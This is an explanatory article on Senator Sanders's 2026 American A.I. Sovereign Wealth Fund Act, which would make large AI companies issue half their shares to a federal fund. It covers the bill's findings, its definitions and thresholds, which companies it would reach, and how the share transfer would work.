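# The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: what Senator Sanders's bill requires and how it would work

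## What is the bill, and where does it stand?

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is a U.S. Senate bill that would give the federal government a half share in the country's large AI businesses. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced it as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. Companies would hand over newly issued shares rather than money. A new trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and seven commissioners would vote them, put directors on the companies' boards and manage the fund. Congress could draw on the fund each year for payments to the public and for purposes such as health care, education and housing. The bill has not become law and has almost no chance of doing so in the current Congress.

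The bill relies on a few ideas from company law and tax law. A share is a unit of ownership in a corporation. It normally gives its holder part of any dividend the company pays, a claim on whatever is left if the company winds up, and a vote at shareholder meetings. Shareholders' most important vote is for the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves major decisions such as mergers. Some companies issue classes of shares with different voting power so that founders can keep control after selling most of the company.

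Dilution means that existing owners hold a smaller percentage of a company after it issues new shares to someone else. For example, a person with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10 percent of it. If the company issues 25 new shares to a newcomer, the original owner still has 10 shares, but now out of 125, which is 8 percent.

An excise tax is a tax on a particular activity or product, such as the sale of gasoline, rather than on income or property. The bill taxes the activity of running a large AI business. It measures size by gross receipts, the money a business takes in before subtracting costs. A company with $300 million in sales and $500 million in costs has gross receipts of $300 million even though it lost $200 million, so a company can owe this tax without ever having made a profit.

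A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Norway's, the largest, was started with oil revenue and now holds more than $2 trillion. Such funds usually start with cash and use it to buy a range of assets, whereas Sanders's fund would start with shares, all in one industry.

### From speech to bill

Sanders announced the plan at the start of June 2026, in a New York Times essay and a speech on the Senate floor. (Fortune (2026) dates the announcement to 2 June, but the Congressional Record dates the speech to 1 June.) The speech, Sanders's *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), already contained the core of the plan: a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, with votes and board seats for the government and direct payments to the public. It did not specify how large a company would have to be to owe the tax, or mention a commission.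 The Times essay also omitted both details, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The bill's text of 18 June added details that Sanders's speech had left out. It set a threshold of $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, created a seven-member commission, and required companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two. Sanders had spoken of "equal representation" on each company's board, but the text gives the government only as many seats as its shares can win.

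Sanders's office published a press release and a summary with the bill's text, but neither has legal force. The press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, again describes the tax as "one-time," and much of the press coverage repeated the phrase. The phrase is not quite right, because under the bill a company would owe more shares whenever it later issued new ones.

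### The reasons in the findings

The bill opens with ten findings, which are numbered statements of why Congress is acting. They aren't binding, but courts sometimes consult them when a law's purpose is in dispute. Sanders argues in them that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates, and that AI is such a resource because its economic value derives from "humanity's collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations of many generations. He says a small number of "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" this work from hundreds of millions of people, without permission or payment, and concludes that the wealth AI generates must benefit humanity.

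Most of the remaining findings describe precedents. Sixty-seven countries operate more than 100 sovereign wealth funds, and six American states control over $300 billion in such funds. A Texas fund that the bill dates to 1845 distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the amounts listed in the findings vary widely from year to year: $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

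The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks because Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anybody pumped it, whereas the world's books and conversations were never common property. A novel belongs to its author or publisher, and if an AI company copied it unlawfully, the author has the legal claim. The argument therefore requires a step that turns millions of private claims into one public claim, and the findings don't include one. The reasoning applies most clearly to companies that trained models on other people's writing, but the tax would also reach companies that run data centers, build advanced robots or make AI chips, even though making chips doesn't involve copying anyone's writing.

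In the last finding, on support from the industry, Sanders quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on a "Public Wealth Fund"; its rival Anthropic on a sovereign wealth fund that would spread AI wealth more equitably; and Elon Musk on a "universal HIGH INCOME". All three have favored sharing the gains from AI in some form, but in these quotations none of them endorses a compulsory transfer of half a company. Musk was talking about federal checks, which don't require public ownership. According to Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, and he also mentioned "universal capital accounts".

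### Where the design comes from

Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, worked out the idea of a tax on AI companies that is payable in shares. Sanders cited their proposal in his Times essay as a basis for the bill, according to TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai and the American Ai Sovereign Wealth* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz argued in *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Journal of Tax Law, that partial public ownership would address four harms of generative AI at once: unauthorized use of creative work, job loss, algorithmic discrimination, and concentration of wealth.

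The argument for taking shares instead of cash is based on timing and control. Young technology companies tend to lose money for years, so an income tax collects little from them until they already dominate their markets, whereas a stake has value from the start. An owner also has direct access to information and can object before harm occurs, while a regulator usually reacts afterward.

In their article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz also address the problem of private claims. They argue that AI developers took not only copyrighted works but also conversations, faces and voices, to which everyone has an equal claim. On this view, society as a whole was wronged and should receive the remedy. That is a better argument than anything in the bill's findings, but it would give a novelist whose entire output went into a training set no larger claim on the fund than a neighbor who has never written anything.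 Bearer-Friend and Polcz can reply that licensing schemes would bring creators only nominal sums, and that their tax would still allow private lawsuits.

The bill adopts many of the article's proposals. The professors discussed several forms the stake could take. In one, a company hands over shares of each type in proportion to what it has outstanding. In another, it first moves its AI into a separate entity and then hands over part of that entity. Sanders combined the two and made the separation far stricter than a transfer to a subsidiary. The article also suggested exempting firms below a certain revenue, requiring large buyers of AI to report their purchases to the tax authorities, and aiming the tax at "systemically important actors". The bill has a version of each and also uses the phrase "systemically important".

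The bill differs from Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article in how it defines AI and in the size of the public stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz thought most definitions of AI were too narrow or too vague, and suggested that the Treasury could issue one and amend it as companies found ways around it. Sanders wrote detailed definitions into the bill. The article calls its tax a "moderate intervention", and a footnote about the risk of corruption contrasts concentrated government investments with "broad, but low-level, holdings" across a whole sector. The bill's 50 percent stake in every large AI company is broad but not low-level. Bearer-Friend and Polcz conceded that their tax would make investment in AI less attractive, because new investors would expect dilution, and that a public voice on boards could slow some development. They judged both drawbacks to be smaller than the harms of AI. The deterrent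 to investment is presumably much larger at 50 percent than at a few percent.

Despite this, Bearer-Friend and Polcz still support the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they wrote that Sanders had "put our idea into practice", and in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, they called the bill the first AI tax in history.

### The text, section by section

The bill has four sections. In the version that Sanders's office released, section 3 takes up 33 of the 38 pages.

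| Part of the bill | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section 1 | Short title |
| Section 2 | The ten findings |
| Section 3(a) | The excise tax: who owes it, how much, and the definitions |
| Section 3(b) | The fund that would hold the shares and the commission that would run it |
| Section 3(c)–(e) | Reports from large buyers of AI products; penalties for underpaying or failing to file |
| Section 3(f) | Rules for companies that move their legal home abroad |
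| Section 3(g)–(h) | Clerical changes; a start date 90 days after enactment |
| Section 4 | The split between AI and other businesses, under the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and antitrust agency |

The version from Sanders's office is a draft from just before introduction, with blanks for the bill number and committee. The official catalog entry for the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) has the same title and lists provisions of federal law that also appear in the draft, including the tax code chapters on information returns and trust funds. This suggests that the introduced bill is the same in substance, although the list would not show small changes in wording.

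### The rival plans

President Trump and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also want the public to have a stake in AI companies, but a smaller one that the companies would agree to. Altman had been pitching the idea privately to administration officials well before Sanders went public, Fortune reported. On 5 June Trump said that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public", Columbia Gorge News reported. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that he was discussing voluntary stakes and gave the example of a 2 percent share in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Half of the same company would be worth $1.5 trillion. By early July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake and hoped that other AI companies would do the same, though the talks were very preliminary, according to a Financial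 Times report cited in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, Tom's Hardware noted. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a 28 August briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

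Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard the voluntary route as a form of corruption, in which companies buy lighter regulation with stock. They expect it to produce shares without votes, or only rights to some revenue, under an arrangement that this administration or the next could cancel. There is no deal yet to check this prediction against, but the worry about incentives is reasonable. Axios made a similar point about OpenAI's offer, saying that a government that owned part of the company would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of a model. Sanders's plan would create the same conflict, with a stake ten times as large. He has to argue that the shares would be held by a commission with public duties, instead of a president who negotiated for them.

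### Status in December 2026

Sanders introduced S. 4825 without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it the same day to its Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. In mid-August, two months later, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), an entry on a bill-tracking service, still listed a single sponsor and showed no hearing, committee vote or revision since the referral.

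There appears to be no companion bill in the House of Representatives. This matters more than usual because the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start there. Sanders told reporters in June that he was talking to other senators but had not spoken with the White House about the bill. Roll Call judged passage unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. As of early December, the committee, both chambers and the president have about four weeks to act, which is far too little time for a contested tax of this size. Sanders, whose term runs until January 2031, could reintroduce the bill in the next Congress under a new number, and could change its text.

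## Which companies would have to pay?

The tax would fall on every "applicable AI company", which the Senate text defines in a proposed section 5000E of the tax code. A corporation or partnership would be one if it engages in an "applicable AI trade or business" in a tax year that begins after 31 December 2025 and its gross receipts from such business exceed $200 million in the calendar year in which that tax year begins. An applicable trade or business is one whose activities are "related to" AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services, or researching, producing or manufacturing advanced robotics.

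For most companies, 2026 would be the first year that counts. A company whose tax year starts on 1 July 2026 would still add up its receipts from January to December, unless it elects to use its own tax year. Exceeding the threshold in a single year would be enough. The bill measures receipts using rules from Section 448(c) of the existing tax code, such as the one that scales up a short tax year to twelve months, but it leaves out that section's three-year averaging for small businesses. The sponsor's summary gives the threshold as "$200 million or more", but under the bill's text a company with exactly $200 million would owe nothing.

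The test does not depend on profit, stock market value or number of employees. A laboratory that investors value at $30 billion would owe nothing if it had nothing to sell, because money from investors isn't a gross receipt. A distributor that sells $201 million of AI servers at a thin margin would owe half its shares.

### How broad the wording is

The phrase "related to" makes the test much broader than a list of four industries. An electrical contractor that wires AI data centers has activities related to them, and so does a manufacturer of cooling pumps or a lender that specializes in financing them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, a report for tax professionals, lists the four fields without the phrase, and most readers would probably expect the definition to work that way. The Treasury would have to use its general power to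 write regulations to decide when a connection to AI is too remote.

The bill could also count revenue that has little to do with AI, because a company adds up all its receipts "from such trades or businesses", not only those from the AI activity within them. Suppose an electric utility has $3 billion in sales, including $50 million to an AI data center. If supplying electricity is a single business that is partly related to AI data centers, a literal reading counts all $3 billion. If sales to the data center are a separate business, the utility is far below the threshold. The second reading is surely closer to what Sanders intended, since the bill elsewhere requires companies to split their AI business from everything else, but the bill doesn't say where to draw the boundary.

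The bill also defines "trade or business" more broadly than usual. It cites two paragraphs of section 469 of the tax code to bring in research and experimentation, as well as activities people carry on to produce income, such as holding property for rent. A landlord therefore couldn't avoid the tax by arguing that collecting rent is an investment rather than a business.

Section 5000E does not define artificial intelligence and leaves the definition to the Treasury, much as Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested. The omission matters most for robots, which are taxable only if they include AI.

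### Data centers and the equipment in them

The bill defines an AI data center as all the buildings, equipment and other fixed items that one company or corporate group owns or operates on a single site, or on adjoining or connected sites, regardless of the number of occupants. A site qualifies if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", but the bill sets no numerical threshold for that phrase.

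A site can also qualify without running any AI. Its power capacity or peak load must be above 20 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 16,000 American homes. It must also either be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of computers, or use liquid cooling, which circulates liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware. A bitcoin mine with submerged machines could meet this test, and so could a computing center where an oil company processes seismic surveys.

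This second route is presumably meant to make the tax easier to enforce. An auditor can measure a power connection and inspect the cooling pipes, but can't easily find out what thousands of tenants' computers are calculating, and an owner could claim that AI was a minor use. The drawback is that the tax also reaches companies whose only connection to AI is owning the kind of building that AI companies like to rent.

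The definition of AI computing infrastructure makes this problem larger. It covers computer chips and any product that contains them, such as a server, network switch or storage drive, if the item "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run AI models at scale. Since a bitcoin mine can count as an AI data center, the storage drives and network switches sold to it can count as AI computing infrastructure. The manufacturer's liability then depends on whether its customers' buildings count as AI data centers. Manufacturers often sell through distributors and may not know where a product ends up, and the bill has no rule for a seller who doesn't know.

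### AI services and the training threshold

The bill defines "AI services" narrowly, as developing, distributing or selling an AI model whose training took at least 10^25 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the number of operations is a rough measure of how much a developer has put into training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

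Each year, the Treasury secretary, in coordination with the Commerce secretary, would adjust the threshold for improvements in training methods after the bill's enactment, so that it remains equivalent to 10^25 operations. (Leddy gives the job to the Commerce secretary alone.) The threshold would presumably fall as methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, the new threshold would be 5 × 10^24. The adjustment would prevent developers from escaping the tax just by training more efficiently, but officials would have to estimate each year how much more efficient the industry has become, mostly from information that companies keep secret.

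The bill also lowers its compute threshold over time, whereas researchers have discussed raising the thresholds in safety rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to handle a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the European threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass in the following months. A falling threshold is easier to defend in a tax than in a safety law, because a company owes nothing unless it also has more than $200 million in receipts.

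### How many models exceed it

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that probably took fewer but that it can't rule out. The list runs only to about the middle of 2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher than 33 and probably much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, predicted a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

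Nobody outside the companies can give an exact figure, because many developers don't publish how much computing they used. Where Epoch AI lacks details such as a model's size and the amount of training data, it estimates the computing from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose true figures were known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a large error for a model near the threshold. Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 operations, is exactly at the threshold. The developer's statements about the later Inflection-2.5 imply about 8.4 × 10^24, slightly below the threshold, but Epoch AI placed it at the threshold because it outperformed Inflection-2.

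According to more recent information from Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training computing have typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A model below 10^26 could still be well over the bill's threshold of 10^25. But if leading models keep improving without much more computing, the yearly adjustment to the threshold would matter more than the starting figure.

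Which companies have to pay would also depend on how the Treasury counts training operations. Developers now often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's own training might take far fewer than 10^25 operations even though it depends on a model that took many more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that rules often fail to account for distillation, the generation of artificial training data and later stages of training. The bill doesn't account for them either, and it doesn't settle whether a company that makes small changes to somebody else's large model has "developed" a model above the threshold.

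The tax would fall on companies, though, so the number of developers matters more than the number of models. Twelve organizations developed the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. If the bill covered only developers of very large models, it would apply to few companies. It would apply to more because it also covers "distribution, or sale" and the other three fields.

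### Robots

The bill sets no training or electricity threshold for advanced robotics. The definition covers any fully or partly automated machine for commercial or industrial use that relies on AI to work "with partial or full independence from direct human control". Warehouse robots and driverless taxis clearly fit. A surgical robot that only copies a surgeon's hand movements probably doesn't, because a person controls it directly, and a home robot vacuum may not, because its use isn't commercial. An office elevator whose software learns when to expect passengers does fit, since it uses AI to run partly on its own for a commercial purpose, though Sanders's office presumably didn't intend to cover elevators.

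For robots, the bill refers to "researching, producing, or manufacturing" them, while for the other three fields it refers to the thing itself, such as AI data centers. A retailer that only uses robots in its warehouses is therefore less likely to have to pay than one that builds its own.

### Companies under common control

A company can't stay below the $200 million threshold by splitting into smaller companies with the same owner. For the receipts test, the bill combines all businesses that count as a single employer under section 52 of the tax code. Section 52 groups companies in which a common parent holds more than 50 percent, and it can also group companies that belong to the same few people. If a parent owns three subsidiaries with $80 million each in AI receipts, the bill counts each as part of a group with $240 million, which is above the threshold.

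A technology company that owns a minority stake in an AI start-up, such as 30 percent, would not normally add the start-up's receipts to its own.

The rule works for adding up a group's receipts but leaves unclear which of its companies must pay. It treats the group as one person only "for purposes of determining aggregate gross receipts", while the tax applies to "any" qualifying corporation. Under a literal reading, a subsidiary with $5 million in AI receipts could owe half its own shares because its parent's group is large. If the parent also had an AI business and handed over half of its shares, the government would own 50 percent of the subsidiary directly and another 25 percent through the parent, or 75 percent in total. That can't be what Sanders wants, since the bill is built around a 50 percent stake. The text doesn't prevent it, though the Treasury probably could by regulation.

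### Five companies

OpenAI is the simplest case because it develops and sells models above the training threshold, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, about 100 times the $200 million revenue threshold. The bill would also reach much smaller developers. A developer that sells only $20-a-month subscriptions would cross $200 million in annual revenue with about 833,000 subscribers.

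The chip maker Nvidia reported $130.5 billion in revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. About $115 billion of that came from its data-center business, an average of more than $200 million a day. Companies that make memory or power-control chips for both phones and servers are harder to classify, because they would have to sort their sales by where the chips end up. A company with $1 billion in sales would qualify if more than a fifth of those sales went to AI data centers.

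Digital Realty, which rents out data-center space, reported about $5.6 billion in revenue for 2024. It could owe the tax without developing a model or owning an AI chip, because the definition covers owners of sites with many occupants. It would reach the $200 million threshold if just under 4 percent of its revenue came from qualifying sites. A landlord with one site is much less likely to owe the tax. At an assumed rent of $150 a month per kilowatt, a 20-megawatt building brings in $36 million a year, and the landlord would need about 111 megawatts to reach the threshold.

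A reseller is also covered, even if it had no part in training the model. A company that sells $250 million of access to another firm's model and passes $225 million on to the developer keeps only $25 million, but its gross receipts are $250 million. It might fall below the threshold by acting as the developer's agent for a commission, so that customers' payments don't count as its own receipts.

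It is less clear whether the bill covers companies that build products on someone else's model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Cursor has relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its customers use a model without receiving it, so it's debatable whether this counts as "distribution" or "sale". But the bill requires only that the business be "related to" AI services, and it would be hard to argue that Cursor's isn't. If that reading is right, a large part of the software industry would qualify as it adds AI to its products.

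Symbotic, for example, builds automated warehouse systems and reported about $2.2 billion in revenue for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Few people would list this robot maker among the largest AI companies, but it would almost certainly owe half its shares because its machines move goods for commercial customers with little direct human control.

### Are these "the largest AI companies"?

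A few very large companies would supply most of the fund's wealth, even without their non-AI businesses, which the government wouldn't take. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with significant AI-related activities, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, account for more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would give the public a stake in "the largest AI companies in America", which mostly describes where the value lies but misstates who would owe the tax.

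Many companies would owe the tax. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* called the universe of AI companies "massive" on the day of the announcement and noted that the bill reaches well beyond businesses that sell the output of models. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a center-right policy institute, also expects the tax to extend beyond the industry's leading firms. A business with $200 million in sales is substantial, but few people would ordinarily call it "systemically important", the phrase in the tax's title. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set a much higher line for stricter supervision of large banks, at $50 billion in assets, and later raised it to $250 billion, though assets and sales aren't directly comparable.

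Sanders could defend the lower threshold by saying that today's small AI company may dominate its market in three years, so the public should get its stake early. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar argument for taking shares in the first place. But that argument supports taxing companies before they become the largest, which doesn't fit how Sanders's office has presented the bill.

### The cliff at $200 million

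One dollar of AI receipts above $200 million would take a company from owing nothing to owing half its shares. Economists call this a notch, a point where a tiny increase in activity causes a large jump in tax. It gives owners a reason to keep their companies from growing past the threshold.

Suppose investors value a company at ten times its receipts. With $200 million in receipts, it is worth $2 billion, all of which belongs to its owners. With $201 million, it is worth $2.01 billion, but the owners hold only half, or about $1.005 billion. Their half would not be worth $2 billion until receipts reached $400 million, so some owners would keep receipts from passing $200 million by turning away customers, delaying contracts into January or selling part of the business to an unrelated owner.

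Owners might also sell the whole company to a large AI company that has already paid the tax. A buyer that pays in cash issues no new shares, so it owes no additional tax on the purchase. If subsidiaries don't owe the tax separately, a start-up worth $2 billion might bring its owners only $1 billion as an independent company but close to $2 billion in a sale. This would encourage small companies to sell themselves to their largest competitors, even though the bill lists fair competition among its goals.

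The best reply is that the cliff matters only to companies that expect to stay near it. A start-up that hopes to reach $5 billion in sales would gain little by stopping at $199 million, because its owners would have all of a small company instead of half of a very large one. Successful AI companies have also grown so fast that some could go from $200 million to $400 million in sales within months. Their investors would know about the tax from the beginning and would pay less for shares. That lower price is a cost, but it comes from the size of the stake and would exist wherever Congress set the threshold.

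This reply works well for model developers but much less well for robot makers, equipment suppliers and landlords. These companies may grow by 10 percent a year and could spend about seven years between $200 million and $400 million, so they have a strong incentive to stop growing. A gradual scale would help. The government's share could rise from nothing at $200 million to 50 percent at $1 billion, or 6.25 percentage points for every additional $100 million. Companies would then have to issue more shares to the government as they grew. This is more complicated than a single transfer, but the bill already requires further transfers whenever a company issues new shares.

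### If receipts fall again

The bill has no rule for a company that pays the tax and later drops below $200 million. It doesn't provide for returning the shares, so the government would presumably keep them. It is unclear whether the company would remain an "applicable AI company", and several other provisions depend on that status.

The definition applies to a company that is engaged in AI business "for any taxable year" after 2025 and whose receipts for that year exceed the threshold. "Any" could mean that one qualifying year covers a company permanently, or that the Treasury applies the test each year. The yearly reading seems more natural for a tax, but it produces odd results. A company whose receipts fell to $190 million could shrink the government's percentage by issuing new shares to private investors without giving the government a matching amount. The Commission would keep the votes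 attached to its shares, but its specific duty to place representatives on boards covers only applicable AI companies. The company might also be free to return to other lines of business.

If the company then passed $200 million again, it isn't clear whether it would owe a second initial payment to restore the government's share to 50 percent, or only a share of whatever it issued from then on. Under the permanent reading, none of this arises, but a company that had one exceptional year in 2026 and then shrank to a tenth of its size would stay under the bill's rules indefinitely.

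## How would the government get its 50 percent?

A company that owed the tax would pay by creating new shares and giving them to the Treasury, which would transfer them to the fund. This is legally an excise tax, but the company would owe a number of shares rather than a sum of money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that their own version could count as an excise tax but would probably work like a property tax economically. The same is true of the bill, since a company with $201 million in AI receipts and one with $20 billion would both give up half their ownership.

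### Stock, not profits or receipts

Gross receipts determine only which companies owe the tax, and profits play no part in the calculation. Several published accounts wrongly describe it as a tax on profits. *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits* (Moran, 2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, described "a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' profits". The article appeared two weeks before the bill's text, but Sanders had already written in his New York Times essay of 1 June, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the tax was "not on the profits" and that companies would pay it in stock.

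The opposite mistake appears in R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, a critique from a free-market policy institute that came out after the text. It describes the tax as a levy on gross receipts and concludes that AI companies would lose the ability to reinvest that money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, from a libertarian magazine, contains both versions: it praises the taxing of gross receipts as a shrewd move and also explains, correctly, that companies would pay in newly issued shares. (The headline is wrong too, because Sanders's office estimated a payment of about $1,000 a year.)

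The three versions would affect a company differently. Suppose a company has $1 billion in receipts, $1.3 billion in costs and a market value of $20 billion. A 50 percent tax on profits would collect nothing, because the company lost $300 million. A 50 percent tax on receipts would take $500 million in cash, which the company would have to borrow or raise from investors. The bill would take shares worth $10 billion but none of the company's cash. The owners would lose far more than under R Street's version, but the company's budget for chips and researchers would stay the same. R Street's objection about reinvestment therefore fails as stated, although the bill would make it harder for companies to raise new money.

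The tax is easier to calculate in shares than in dollars. A dollar tax equal to half a company's value would require an official to decide what the company is worth, and owners of companies without a stock-market price would dispute the answer for years. To calculate this tax, the Treasury needs only the number of shares of each class, which companies already record. Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly expected low compliance costs because large firms routinely issue shares.

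### Why the number of shares doubles

The bill sets the amount of tax by its result. Immediately after payment, the Treasury must hold 50 percent of all outstanding shares, meaning the shares that the company has issued and that investors or others still hold. If a company has N shares outstanding and issues T new ones to the Treasury, the total becomes N + T, and the bill requires that

T / (N + T) = 1/2

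For the government to own 50 percent of a company, the company would have to issue it as many new shares as already exist. In American Action Forum's example, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more, for a total of 200.

A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to give the Treasury a 50 percent stake, because issuing 50 would give it only 50 of 150 shares, or a third. For any target fraction r, the number of new shares is N × r / (1 − r), where N is the number of existing shares. The same company would issue about 2 new shares for a 2 percent stake, 5.3 for the 5 percent stake that OpenAI considered offering, and 150 for the 60 percent that the bill requires from companies that underpay. Each existing owner would keep (1 − r) of their previous percentage, so a 50 percent stake for the Treasury would halve it.

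The government could have reached the same percentages by taking half of each shareholder's existing shares. But it would have had to collect from millions of people and funds, many of them abroad, and it would have been openly taking their property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz emphasize that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them. That distinction may not reassure investors who lose half the value of their holdings, but it could matter in court.

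The bill also bars companies from paying with existing shares, including "treasury" shares, which are shares a company has bought back and kept (the name has nothing to do with the U.S. Treasury). Without this rule, a company worth $200 billion could borrow $100 billion, buy half of its shares from investors at the market price and give those to the Treasury. The Treasury would hold the required 50 percent, but the company would have $100 billion in new debt, so the stake would be worth $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The old shareholders would have $100 billion in cash and $50 billion in shares, so they would lose $50 billion instead of $100 billion.

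### Overriding the company's own rules

A company's charter normally limits how many shares it can issue. A company with 100 million shares outstanding might be authorized to issue 150 million in total, and it would need a shareholder vote to raise the limit. Founders with a majority of the votes could then block the tax. The bill prevents this by requiring the company to issue the shares regardless of anything in its charter, bylaws or other governing documents, including share limits and approval requirements.

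This override may not cover every promise a company has made to its investors. Investors in start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which they can convert into common shares, the kind that founders and employees hold. Many of these investors have anti-dilution protection, which means that if the company later issues shares for less than they paid, each preferred share converts into more common shares. The Treasury would pay nothing for its shares, so issuing them could trigger this protection. Under a widely used formula, doubling the number of shares for no payment would double the number of common shares each preferred share converts into.

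Suppose founders and employees hold 60 common shares, investors hold 40 preferred shares, and the Treasury receives 60 and 40 to match. If each preferred share still converts into one common share, the investors own 20 percent of the company and the founders and employees own 30 percent. If each converts into two, the investors own 28.6 percent and the founders and employees 21.4 percent. The Treasury owns half either way. The bill clearly overrides a charter clause that would stop the company from issuing shares to the Treasury, but it doesn't clearly cancel one that compensates some investors afterward at the expense of other shareholders. Congress or the Treasury would have to settle this, because a great deal of money would depend on it.

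### Shares with different votes

A company with several classes of shares would have to give the Treasury some of each, in "exact proportion" to the shares outstanding, "including by class of interest". This would prevent founders from keeping control by handing over only shares with few or no votes.

For example, suppose a company's founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10 percent of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, and can win any ordinary vote alone. The tax gives the Treasury another 10 ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares, which raises the total to 380 votes. The Treasury then has 50 percent of the votes, the founder has 26.3 percent, and the other investors have 23.7 percent.

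If the company could instead give the Treasury 100 one-vote shares, the Treasury would own half the company but have only 100 of 290 votes, or 34.5 percent. The founder would also have 100 votes, so the two would compete for the other investors' support.

A common charter clause that converts ten-vote shares into one-vote shares when their holder transfers them could have a similar result. Under the bill, the Treasury secretary receives the shares and the law then transfers them to the fund. A company could argue that this second transfer cancels the extra votes. The argument would probably fail, since both holders are the U.S. government and the bill is plainly meant to provide matching classes, but adding a sentence to the bill would rule it out.

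Bearer-Friend and Polcz warned in their article that this method would give the public equal ownership in different companies but not necessarily equal control. This is a problem when the stake is small. If the tax left the Treasury with 2 percent of each class in the example, the founder would still have 51.6 percent of the votes, so the Treasury's votes could never change a result. In a company without a dominant founder, the same 2 percent might decide a close vote. At 50 percent the problem mostly disappears, because half of every class carries half of all the votes, and no founder could have more votes than the Treasury.

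Matching existing share classes also gives the public some protection that a special government share would lack. Other investors would hold the same kinds of shares as the Treasury, so managers couldn't easily reduce the value of the public's shares without reducing the value of everyone else's. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, writes that Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities.

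### Partnerships and nonprofits

Partnerships don't have stock, so the bill counts any "capital or profits interest" instead. A capital interest is a claim on what the partners would receive if the business sold everything and closed today. A profits interest is a claim on future gains only, and partnerships often give one to managers who haven't invested money. Suppose one partner has 80 percent of the capital, the other has 20 percent, and they split the profits equally. After the tax, the Treasury has half of the capital and half of the profits. The first partner has 40 percent of the capital, the second has 10 percent, and each has 25 percent of the profits.

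Partnership agreements are often more complicated than this. Partners may divide the first $100 million of profit one way and the rest another, or assign losses differently from gains. The Treasury would need rules for matching such terms, whereas a share of stock comes with its terms already set.

Nonprofit corporations appear to escape the requirement because they generally have no owners and no stock for the Treasury to receive. Bearer-Friend and Polcz said that an equity tax could reach tax-exempt organizations, either through a subsidiary that issues shares or through governance rights in the nonprofit itself. The bill includes neither method for a nonprofit that runs an AI business directly. This gap wouldn't exempt OpenAI, whose operating company has shareholders, including a nonprofit foundation.

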